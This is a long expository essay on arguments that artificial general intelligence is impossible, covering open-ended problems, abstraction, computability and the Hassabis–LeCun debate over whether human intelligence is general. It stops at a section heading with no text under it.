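# Open-ended problems, abstraction and computability in general intelligence

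## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system that could handle the range of intellectual tasks that people handle, including tasks for which nobody prepared it. Most of the debate about AGI concerns when and how it will arrive. In a smaller body of work, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists argue that it cannot exist. One of their arguments starts from the observation that people keep meeting problems that nobody listed for them, and usually cope. On this view, coping requires abstraction, the ability to treat many different cases alike by ignoring irrelevant details, and no step-by-step procedure can supply abstraction over an unlimited range.

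The argument from abstraction, if it is sound, rules out every type of computer, so it is a stronger claim than scepticism about present systems. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, considers AGI possible within five years. In the same report, the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that today's large language models are intelligent, because he thinks real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training. His doubts are about one type of machine, and he is working on another kind of AI himself.

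René Descartes made the oldest version of this argument in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He proposed two tests for telling people from machines that looked like them and imitated their actions as closely as possible. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said in its presence. Second, it might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". Descartes thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. In the usage of his time, that meant impossible for all practical purposes, so he was not claiming a proof. He did not take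 excellence at a single task as a sign of reason, since a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than a person does.

Clockwork fits this description well, since a craftsman has to cut a part for each movement. A modern computer does not fit it. One fixed arrangement of parts carries out any program that a person loads into it, so a critic of machine intelligence now has to argue that no program would be general enough. That takes three premises:

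1. Human perception and action range over an unbounded set of distinct problems.
2. Handling that range requires abstraction across problems.
3. No computable method, meaning no procedure that a computer could carry out, achieves such abstraction.

The conclusion is that no computer is generally intelligent. Anyone who accepts the premises, and grants that people cope with open-ended problems, must also conclude that human brains do something no computer could do.

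The argument's opponents reject different premises. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy rejects the first, arguing in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that people have general ability only within the domains open to humans, and that tests such as Turing's, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, cover only those domains. Other opponents reject the second premise and expect broad competence to come from a large enough stock of learned skills. They can cite the steady rise in benchmark scores, but so can people who think that computers do abstract, and the scores alone do not show which group is right.

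The third premise is the most disputed. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), describe the main theoretical objection to their view. It holds that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. They answer that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that a builder of AGI would have to model. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, had already replied to an earlier book of theirs in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He thinks they show that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible, and that a perfect model of the brain may not be necessary. Even if nobody could write a program for AGI, such a program could still exist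 in principle. Only the third premise, as worded above, supports the conclusion that there is no such program.

### Problem spaces and ill-structured problems

In this report, a problem consists of a situation, a goal and a way to tell whether someone has reached the goal. The standard account of how people solve problems comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), they distinguished the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. The problem space is a particular solver's representation of the problem, which consists of the states the solver can consider, the moves between them and the goal.

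The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a problem space small enough to write out. A pyramid of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With two discs, each disc can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. The shortest solution takes three moves: the small disc goes to the spare peg, the large disc to the target peg, and the small disc onto the large one. Four discs give 81 states, and Simon and Newell report that adults already find this version a real problem. Five discs give 243 states, and most people find that version very hard.

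People search very little. Subjects who thought aloud considered about ten states a minute. Yet people can play chess, whose problem space Simon and Newell put at perhaps 10<sup>120</sup> states, because they use heuristics, rules of thumb that direct attention to a small, promising region. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and the solver is told that D is 5. That leaves nine digits for nine letters, or 362,880 possible assignments. Trying them all at five a minute would take about fifty days without a break, but many people finish in ten minutes because they start with the column that has the fewest unknowns. There, 5 + 5 makes T zero, with one to carry. This suggests that the size of a problem space is a poor reason to think a machine can't solve the problem, since the same heuristic is easy to program.

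Critics objected that the theory begins only after the solver has a problem space. Simon and Newell accepted much of this criticism and said they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about how people construct one. But they rejected the further claim that all the real work lies in constructing the space. If it did, a second puzzle of the same kind would be trivial, and their subjects did not find it trivial.

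Two years later Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, considered problems that have no space defined in advance. He required a well-structured problem to have a mechanical test for solutions and a space that can represent every state the solver might consider, every move, and everything the solver could learn along the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the space must also reflect the laws of nature accurately, and all of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. An ill-structured problem fails to meet at least one of these requirements. Designing a house fails to meet nearly all of them. There is no definite test for the right house, and the architect may at some point think of geodesic domes, ice or camel's hides, which could lie outside any space drawn up at the start. A whole game of chess is also ill-structured, because the best move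 exists in principle but no player can compute it. Simon even suggested that the world presents only ill-structured problems, which become well structured when somebody prepares them for a solver.

Simon disagreed with the critics of machine intelligence. He argued that the architect is always working on a fairly well-structured part of the job, while a second process notices features of the current design, recalls relevant facts from memory or a handbook, and changes the problem space accordingly. For example, thinking about the heating reminds the architect of an indoor temperature of 70 degrees and the coldest night to expect outside. Simon thought an ordinary problem-solving program joined to a very large memory would work in the same way, so he saw no reason to suppose that ill-structured problems need new kinds of processes.

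Simon's design shows that a problem space can keep changing through computable processes alone. It is less clear how widely this result applies, because the second process recalls what memory already holds, using cues that memory already recognizes, and Simon's paper excludes perception and the understanding of natural language. A critic could reply that the design only shifts the difficulty to recognizing the cues.

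### When two problems count as one

The first premise is a claim about how many problems there are, and counting problems requires a rule for when two of them are the same. For example, in one game, two players alternately claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square with rows 8 1 6, 3 5 7 and 4 9 2, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe.

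Two versions of a problem with the same formal structure may be different problems for the people who have to solve them. *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, an experiment with three equivalent versions of tic-tac-toe, found that a better representation led subjects to learn faster and to arrive at more general strategies. Gunzelmann and Blessing note in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?* that earlier researchers had also found large differences in difficulty among disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi with identical structure.

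The choice of standard can greatly change the count. The puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT uses ten different letters. Replacing them with any ten different letters of the alphabet gives about 19 trillion puzzles if a change of letters makes a new puzzle, but only one if puzzles with the same structure count as the same.

If two problems are distinct whenever any detail differs, the range of human problems is unbounded, but so is the range a thermostat deals with, since no two afternoons are quite alike. If two problems are distinct only when no common treatment covers both, an unbounded range would be a remarkable fact about people, but abstraction could not handle it, because abstraction is a common treatment. Defenders of the argument need a standard in between, one that counts the thermostat's afternoons as a single problem and an architect's commissions as many. It is fair to ask them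 for that standard before granting the first premise.

### Five meanings of "open-ended"

Writers on this subject call the range of human problems open-ended, infinite or unlimited, and they may mean any of five things.

| Claim about a set of problems | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite but vast | A complete list exists in principle, but no machine could get through it | The states of chess, perhaps 10<sup>120</sup> on Simon and Newell's figure |
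| Unbounded | There is no largest possible total, though every actual total is finite | The problems one person meets in a lifetime, since a longer life could always bring more |
| Countably infinite | There are infinitely many, and each has a place in a numbered sequence | All additions of two whole numbers |
| Uncountable | There are so many that every numbered sequence leaves some out | All the ways of sorting the whole numbers into two classes |
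| Not listable in advance | Nobody can write the members down, and no fixed rule can generate them, before they arise | The options that an architect will end up considering for a house, on Simon's account |

Most of the inferences people are tempted to draw from one row to the next are invalid. There are infinitely many additions, yet children learn one procedure that handles them all. The last row does not depend on infinity, since nobody can list the architect's options beforehand even though they are finite in number.

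The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that uncountable sets exist. Each way of sorting the whole numbers into two classes can be written as an endless sequence of yeses and noes, one for each number. Given any numbered list of such sequences, we can construct a new one that differs from the first sequence at its first place, from the second at its second place, and so on. The new sequence is not on the list, so no list can include every sequence. But the problems that someone can state in a finite text are countable, because we can list all finite texts by length and then alphabetically. Anyone who claims that human problems are uncountable must therefore mean that the situations themselves vary continuously, as the exact position of a hand does, and must explain why differences too small for anyone to notice make the problems different.

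The unboundedness in the first premise therefore implies nothing by itself about what computers can do. A stronger claim is that the problems cannot be listed in advance. Its main defenders are biologists, who apply it to affordances, the things that an object or situation offers a particular agent. For example, a step offers a child something to climb.

### What a computer can and cannot compute

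Alan Turing gave "computable" an exact meaning in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealized device with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a state marked as final. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a machine needs two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and halt. The same two rules work for every whole number.

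A function is computable if some Turing machine, on every input, halts with the correct output. The definition sets no limit on time or memory. Perfect chess is computable, because a machine could in principle work through the finite tree of moves, but it is intractable, because no realistic machine would finish. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the rule table of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. This undermines Descartes's argument as he stated it, because one arrangement of parts is enough for every action that has a program.

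The Church–Turing thesis, credited to Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following definite rules. Nobody can prove it outright, because "following definite rules" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that the rival exact definitions of step-by-step calculation all cover the same functions. The thesis also gets some support from how Turing arrived at it. According to *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022), he first examined how people carry out calculations and then showed how a machine could do it in the same way. The thesis concerns only rule-following. A separate and more contested claim, the physical Church–Turing principle, is that a Turing machine can also reproduce everything done by a physical system such as a brain.

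Some well-defined problems have no computable solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose that a program H always solves this problem correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever. If H outputs no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so H cannot exist.

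The same result shows that no rule can list exactly the programs that never stop. A rule can list the programs that do stop by running every program a few steps at a time, in rotation, and writing down each one when it halts. If another rule could list the programs that never stop, anyone could settle the halting problem for a given program by watching both lists until the program appeared on one of them. The programs that never stop are still countable, because each is a finite text.

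The halting problem does not directly establish the third premise of the argument, though *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes part of the way. It argues that if AGI means a system that can solve any problem, no algorithm qualifies, because no algorithm can solve the halting problem. If the definition covers only a restricted class of problems, generality is relative to that class, and the paper concludes that "universal problem solver" merely relabels competence within a bounded domain. The first point is right, but the second understates the significance of the restricted definition. The problems people can solve are also a restricted class, and whether a machine could solve all of them is a substantial question.

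It is also the question that matters, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on how learning agents might simplify their environments, states that no agent can solve the halting problem, "even with an infinite amount of computation power". A defender of the three premises would object that this assumes that human agents compute. It may, but the objection needs evidence that people can solve problems that no program can.

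*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a recent post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attempts a general proof but shifts its standard from human-level to optimal performance. It defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level. The set-up of its central theorem instead measures how far the answers of a computable policy, a program that returns an answer for every problem, fall from the optimal ones. People do not give optimal answers to every problem, so falling short of the optimum is not evidence that a program performs below human level. Rapaport makes the broader point that only a logical or mathematical argument could establish that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is as widely accepted as the halting proof. The lack of an accepted argument does not show that cognition is computable.

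### Abstraction

An abstraction is a representation that leaves out detail so that one treatment covers many cases. Simon and Newell give a good example, though they use it to make a point about problem spaces. A tennis club is organizing a knockout tournament with 109 entrants and wants to pair the players so that the total number of matches is as small as possible. Every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches and there is no need to search through the vast number of possible draws. This reasoning ignores the players' names, the pairings and the order of play, so the same rule, players minus one, gives the number of matches in any knockout tournament.

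A pocket calculator can apply the rule once somebody has it. The third premise is about a different kind of achievement, such as noticing that the pairings do not matter. It is easy to confuse applying an abstraction with discovering one, because a program that applies an abstraction across millions of cases looks very general, even though the generality may have come from the programmer.

The conclusion requires that people find abstractions over a range that no single program could match. Proving this would take a premise about human ability as well as a theorem about machines. It may well be true that every program misses some abstraction, but this isn't enough, because people miss some too. The stronger claim that no program ever finds an abstraction is false. A simple program could count the matches in knockout tournaments of two, three, four and five players, try short formulas in turn,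 and arrive at "players minus one". It would have no explanation of why the formula always holds, but it would have found the formula by itself.

*On Computable Abstractions (A Conceptual Introduction)* (Sánchez Guinea, 2014) examines the gap between using abstractions and finding them. When a programmer defines a category to stand for, say, invoices, the definition gives the computer instructions for reserving memory but no information about invoices. People devise the criteria for such categories and adapt them to each new class of problems. As a remedy, Sánchez Guinea describes a mechanical process that builds categories from the machine's own operations, without a person supplying the grouping. The process describes an operation by its positions in sequences, such as coming first in one and falling between two particular operations in another. Anything else that can fill the same position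 counts as equivalent to it in that respect.

This proposal exists only on paper, but it describes a computable way of forming categories that nobody defined beforehand. It leaves open which operations the machine should examine. Sánchez Guinea makes that selection depend on the purpose at hand, which he places outside the abstracting process. A critic of computable abstraction would say that the hard part is deciding what is worth examining before anyone has defined the task.

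## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

The first premise of the argument against AGI is that human perception and action range over an unbounded set of problems. Its defenders point out that people learn chess, plumbing and quantum physics, although evolution prepared them for none of these. LeCun and several other computer scientists reply that people are specialists who assume that the tasks they can do are all the tasks there are.

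### Language and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky took up Descartes's first test in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) and called the ability behind it the creative aspect of language use. Ordinary speech is unbounded, because speakers keep producing and understanding sentences nobody has said before. It is also not controlled by stimuli, so someone who sees a painting may say anything, or nothing. Yet it is coherent and suits the situation, unlike the output of a random device.

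Unboundedness is easy to reproduce, since a short program can generate ever longer sentences by repeatedly applying a rule that lets one sentence contain another, as in "Ann thinks that Bob knows that it is raining". Appropriateness is harder, because a program that generates every English sentence has no way to choose one that suits an occasion such as a funeral. Conversational programs now respond appropriately much of the time, which Descartes did not expect any machine to do. Chomsky has long maintained that nobody can explain how people do it.

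Noam Chomsky's *Reflections on Language* (1975) distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which may always be beyond them. He has compared people with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, and he sees no reason to think people lack similar gaps. He holds that the inborn structure that lets children learn a language quickly also restricts which languages they can learn, so a mind can be limited and still have an unbounded output.

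In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being can understand. He draws an analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did a few kinds of sum, but a machine that passes a fairly modest threshold can run any program, and later improvements add only speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations has a similar threshold and that people have passed it. Suppose that an alien understood a theory that no human could. If the alien's brain is a physical system, a computer could reproduce its workings, and people could run that computer or carry out the steps themselves on paper. The alien's only advantage would then be speed and memory.

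Deutsch moves too quickly from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk could work through every step of the alien's thinking with a pencil and understand none of it, just as many people do long division without knowing why it works. Deutsch also needs the premise that people could come to think as the alien does, which does not follow from the universality of computers. His argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does. He accepts that AGI must therefore be possible, though he thinks nobody yet knows how to program it. So he agrees with something close to the first premise of the argument against AGI and rejects the third.

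### Goals that people invent

Every problem includes a goal, so the range of human problems can grow when people set themselves new goals. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of one grocery store's car park. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) cite his case in *Goals as reward-producing programs* and report an experiment on how people invent goals. They gave each participant a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system and describe it in ordinary English. In an earlier version of the study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues report that they contacted 192 people, 114 finished, and 98 games remained after exclusions.

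The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language, so that a computer could follow a player's actions and work out the score. They then counted the structures in these programs, ignoring which object each one mentioned, so "the player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" counted as the same structure. They found 126 structures, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences. Three of those five combine to form the simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. Another 63 structures occurred only once. Two of these came from a game in which the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

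These numbers give some support to the idea that people keep producing something new. Structures that occurred only once account for about 12% of all occurrences. Under a statistical rule that Turing devised and I. J. Good published, that share is an estimate of the chance that the next structure will be new to the collection. The estimate is rough because it treats structures from the same game as independent draws, and it applies only to the next few games. The rate would fall as the collection grew, and we can't tell from 98 games in one room whether it would ever reach zero.

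Davidson and colleagues also wrote a program that invents games. It scores each candidate on 89 features, using weights learned by comparing the human games with randomly damaged copies. It then alters games at random and keeps any that belong to a new type or score better than the current example of their type. A second group of 100 people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same type as a human game showed no statistically significant difference from human games on any of seven qualities, including fun and creativity, though the raters did not agree closely with one another. Generated games of types that no participant had invented did worse, scoring about 1.4 points below the human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Some of them combined sensible parts, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks, for no evident reason.

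A finite grammar can generate infinitely many goals, so endless invention does not in itself require anything a computer cannot do. But the researchers wrote this grammar after reading the games, and they extended it when a participant described something it could not express. They excluded games that needed too much interpretation, and they say it isn't obvious how to write an aim such as doing well in school as a program. The program recombines elements people had already invented, and the experiment leaves open whether another program could have added new ones.

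### Chess, Turing machines and the human specialist

LeCun has objected to the term "AGI" for years. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a February 2025 talk in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and said his group at Meta therefore preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, arguing that the brain lacks the speed and memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves that good play requires.

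Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the term AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use for the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

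A brain has finite memory, so it can only approximate a Turing machine, whose tape is endless. A person with unlimited paper comes closer, since people can follow any table of rules. A laptop with unlimited storage also meets this standard, but nobody thinks a new laptop is generally intelligent, because someone still has to supply the program. Hassabis says a general system can *learn* anything computable. That is a much stronger property than being able to run any program, and it doesn't follow from being an approximate Turing machine. He would need to show that brains can find the right program as well as execute it.

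Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out their position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that the usual case for human generality is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. In their view, evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and the skills that come most naturally are the ones most critical to survival, which are not always the simplest. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. Other animals can also do things that people do badly or not at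 all, such as navigating by echoes.

Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence is specialised, because how well someone performs a task is different from how many tasks they can do. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist but is still the more general of the two. Carlsen's defeats by computers show that people reach a low ceiling in tasks that depend on fast search, but not that people can learn only a small set of tasks.

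How well people can echolocate depends partly on whether their instruments count. Some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening, though less precisely than a bat, and engineers have built sonar that works over much greater distances. Hassabis counts instruments, since he cites science and the Boeing 747 as evidence of what brains can do, while LeCun's remarks about chess concern the unaided brain.

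Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. LeCun put the point more bluntly in a lecture described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, saying that all the problems we can imagine "are problems we can fathom or imagine". The remark is a tautology, but it helps show why the feeling of generality is poor evidence. Anyone who lists problems to test human generality will include only those a human could think of. This does not show that the blind spots contain anything, and LeCun's side needs examples to show that they do.

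### Tasks that people cannot learn

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence is not general. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so people are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. His proposed examples of such tasks include recovering a password from the sound of typing, estimating a face from a voice recording, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Specialized programs already do these things to some extent. Yampolskiy thinks that no unaided person could learn to do them, but he cites no attempts to train people, so his word "prove" is too strong. He suggests strengthening the case by estimating how fast people process information and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short to learn a given task.

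Better evidence comes from tasks that people do attempt. In the travelling salesperson problem, the solver looks for the shortest route that visits every town on a map. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that people do much worse when experimenters ask for the longest route instead. They even do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest town. He attributes this to innate assumptions that suit the first task but not the second. Such assumptions are an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data to others. Chollet adds that people can barely handle spaces of four or more dimensions, and he concludes that generality comes in degrees.

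LeCun proposed a more drastic case in 2019, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres mostly carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene. In his example, a surgeon cuts a newborn's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects the fibres in a random but fixed order. This would lose no information, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

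Although this is only a thought experiment, it is a good example because the scrambled task is modest. A million fibres can be ordered in 1,000,000! (1,000,000 factorial) ways, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A machine with this information could unscramble the signal immediately. Scientists could probably work out the order without being told it, because nearby points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so fibres whose signals rise and fall together were probably neighbours. If LeCun is right about the child, the task has a short solution that people could find with instruments but that the visual system could not learn by itself.

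Instruments help only with problems that somebody has thought of. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the mathematician and physicist David Wolpert asks whether human language, and mathematics written in strings of symbols, might prevent us from even posing some questions. The mathematician Richard Hamming had earlier argued, in a comparison Yampolskiy repeats, that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, so it should not be surprising if there were thoughts that people cannot think. Deutsch could answer that strings of symbols are enough to describe any computation. But Wolpert is concerned with whatever such strings might fail to capture, and nobody can give an example of that, because the example would have to be described in those strings.

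### Counting the functions a brain can compute

In his public dispute with Hassabis, LeCun also calculated how many yes/no tasks are possible with the input from one optic nerve. He treated each of the nerve's million fibres as either active or inactive, so that the brain receives a string of a million bits. A yes/no task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, assigns a yes or a no to every possible string. Two fibres would give 4 strings and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 tasks, and three would give 8 strings and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 tasks. A million fibres give N = 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2<sup>N</sup> possible tasks.

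LeCun assumed that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections between nerve cells and that each takes 32 bits to describe, which makes 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Two brains with the same description would compute the same function, so brains can compute at most 2<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> of these functions. A brain can also switch tasks when given an instruction, but a million-bit instruction would add only a million to the exponent. Humans can therefore do at most one in 2<sup>N − 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> of all the tasks. N is so large that subtracting a 16-digit number makes almost no difference to it, so the fraction is practically zero. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

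The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any computer that could be built. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe could compute at most 2<sup>10<sup>80</sup></sup> of the functions, which is also practically none of them. This is because nearly all the functions have no pattern. Any of them can be described by a table of its N answers, which takes N bits, but a shorter description has to use some regularity in those answers. Fewer than 2<sup>N − 10</sup> strings of bits are at least 11 bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one function in a thousand can have a description that saves even 11 bits. No device that anyone could build would have room for a description of any of the others.

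Nobody meets such patternless functions as problems, either, because checking a solution to one would require the function's full table. The count also treats two tasks as different even if they disagree about only one of the N strings. By this measure, a creature that could learn every task that a thousand-page book can describe would still score practically zero, and so would any AGI. The calculation shows that no finite device is general over all functions, so it can't show that people are more specialised than a finite device has to be.

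The count does not contradict Hassabis's claim about architecture. Every one of the 2<sup>N</sup> functions is computable, because a finite table is a kind of program, and Hassabis allowed the learner as much memory as it needs, whereas LeCun held memory fixed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that only the fixed-memory case matters, since real brains have finite memory, time and attention. That is a reasonable choice, but the interesting question is then how much of the *patterned* part of the space people can reach, which the count does not measure.

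### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimization in 1997. In the learning version, a learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to predict the rest. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on the unseen inputs. With yes/no labels, that accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

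A case with three-bit inputs is small enough to check by hand. There are 8 inputs and therefore 256 ways to label them. Suppose that a learner has seen seven of the eight labels:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 111 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | ? |

Most people would notice that the label is "yes" whenever at least two of the bits are 1, and would predict "yes" for 110. A contrary learner might find the same pattern and predict "no". Two of the 256 labellings agree with the seven known labels, one with "yes" for 110 and the other with "no", so each learner is right about one of them. The same holds for each of the 128 possible sets of seven labels, so every learner is right for 128 of the 256 labellings.

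This result depends entirely on treating the 256 labellings as equally likely. Suppose instead that the label depends only on how many bits are 1. The number of ones can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 labellings of this kind. 110 must then have the same label as 011 and 101, which also contain two ones. A learner that predicts this shared label is always right, and one that predicts the opposite is always wrong. If the missing label were for 111, the learner would have to guess, because no other input has three ones.

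In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet replies that the theorem averages over every conceivable problem with equal weight, but the laws of physics make our universe a specialized environment in which some kinds of problem are far more common than others. Yampolskiy also cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who argue that physics favours unusually simple patterns and that artificial neural networks suit such patterns well.

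Micah Goldblum and colleagues tested the reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). They found that the labels in real data sets can be compressed to well below their original size, which would almost never happen if all labellings were equally likely. Networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, such as tables of figures. Even untrained language models gave higher probability to simpler sequences. They conclude that a single learner with a preference for simplicity can do well in many different fields, and that the theorem is no obstacle to this. One weakness is that people chose all these data sets. LeCun could say that they come from the part of the world people find interesting, so they are weak evidence about patterns that people never notice.

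Writers on both sides sometimes misapply the theorem. A procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so an AI system cannot escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, as Yampolskiy suggests it could. In the three-bit case, a learner that looked at the seven labels and then decided whether to be contrary would still predict the eighth correctly in 128 of the 256 possible labelings.

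Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. They say that a learner dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. This is a different claim from the theorem, and it is true only if every task needs its own share. Addition problems don't, because one method solves them all, and a learner needs the energy to find it only once. The energy argument therefore assumes that abstraction across the tasks is unavailable, which is the point at issue in the second and third premises of the argument against AGI. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can harm performance when they compete for the same resources.

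### What "general" means, and what else is in dispute

People in this dispute use at least four standards of generality. The most modest comes from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI is criticized by Goldfeder and colleagues.

| Standard | Who uses it | Do people meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, by definition |
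| Can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Hassabis | Unproven, since being able to run any program does not imply being able to learn it |
| Can learn anything that any other agent can learn | Yampolskiy | No, if even one of his examples holds up |
| Performs well in all computable environments | Legg and Hutter, under the name "universal intelligence" | No, and no finite machine does either |

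Most of what Hassabis and LeCun said to each other is consistent once these standards are separated. Hassabis agrees that finite systems have to specialize. Goldfeder and colleagues, on LeCun's side, agree that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things". Others use "general" in a modest sense. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. In a summary for the University of California, Johnson explains that they do not require mastery of every cognitive task, since no individual has it.

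Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word. They answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who take humans as the model of generality will aim to copy humans, which is too narrow a goal. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead, which a system would have if it could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure this by how quickly the system acquires new skills, because the space of possible skills is "effectively unbounded" and nobody could test them one at a time. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, but the definition needs that limit to exclude endless useless tasks.

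They say their proposal is closest to Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. But they object to his calling human intelligence general even "in a limited sense", and to his using people as the benchmark. The first objection is largely about wording, while the second is a real disagreement about what to build but isn't relevant to whether human abilities have a limit.

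People have learned to do many things their ancestors never did, but nobody has established how much of this comes from a general ability to learn and how much from putting old, specialized skills to new uses. The travelling salesperson results favour the second explanation for at least one kind of problem, because a general ability should not fail when the goal is reversed. The inventions of calculus and aircraft are harder to explain this way, though a defender of specialization can point out that they took many people and many generations, with the help of written records and instruments.

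None of the evidence for specialisation refutes the first premise, which requires only that the human range is unbounded. LeCun's side has given no reason to deny this. A specialist can face an unbounded set of problems within the speciality. Yampolskiy himself notes that people may be general in infinitely many domains but not in all of them, just as the even numbers are infinite but leave out the odd ones.

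Deutsch argues that human understanding is universal because a computer can reproduce what any brain does, and Hassabis argues that brains are general because they approximate Turing machines. Anyone who accepts either argument has given up the third premise, so a critic of AGI who wants to rely on human generality needs grounds for it that do not treat the brain as a computer. Chomsky's observation that people speak appropriately in situations nobody prepared them for is a better starting point, since it describes what people do without assuming how they do it.

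## The view that living things find uses no algorithm could list

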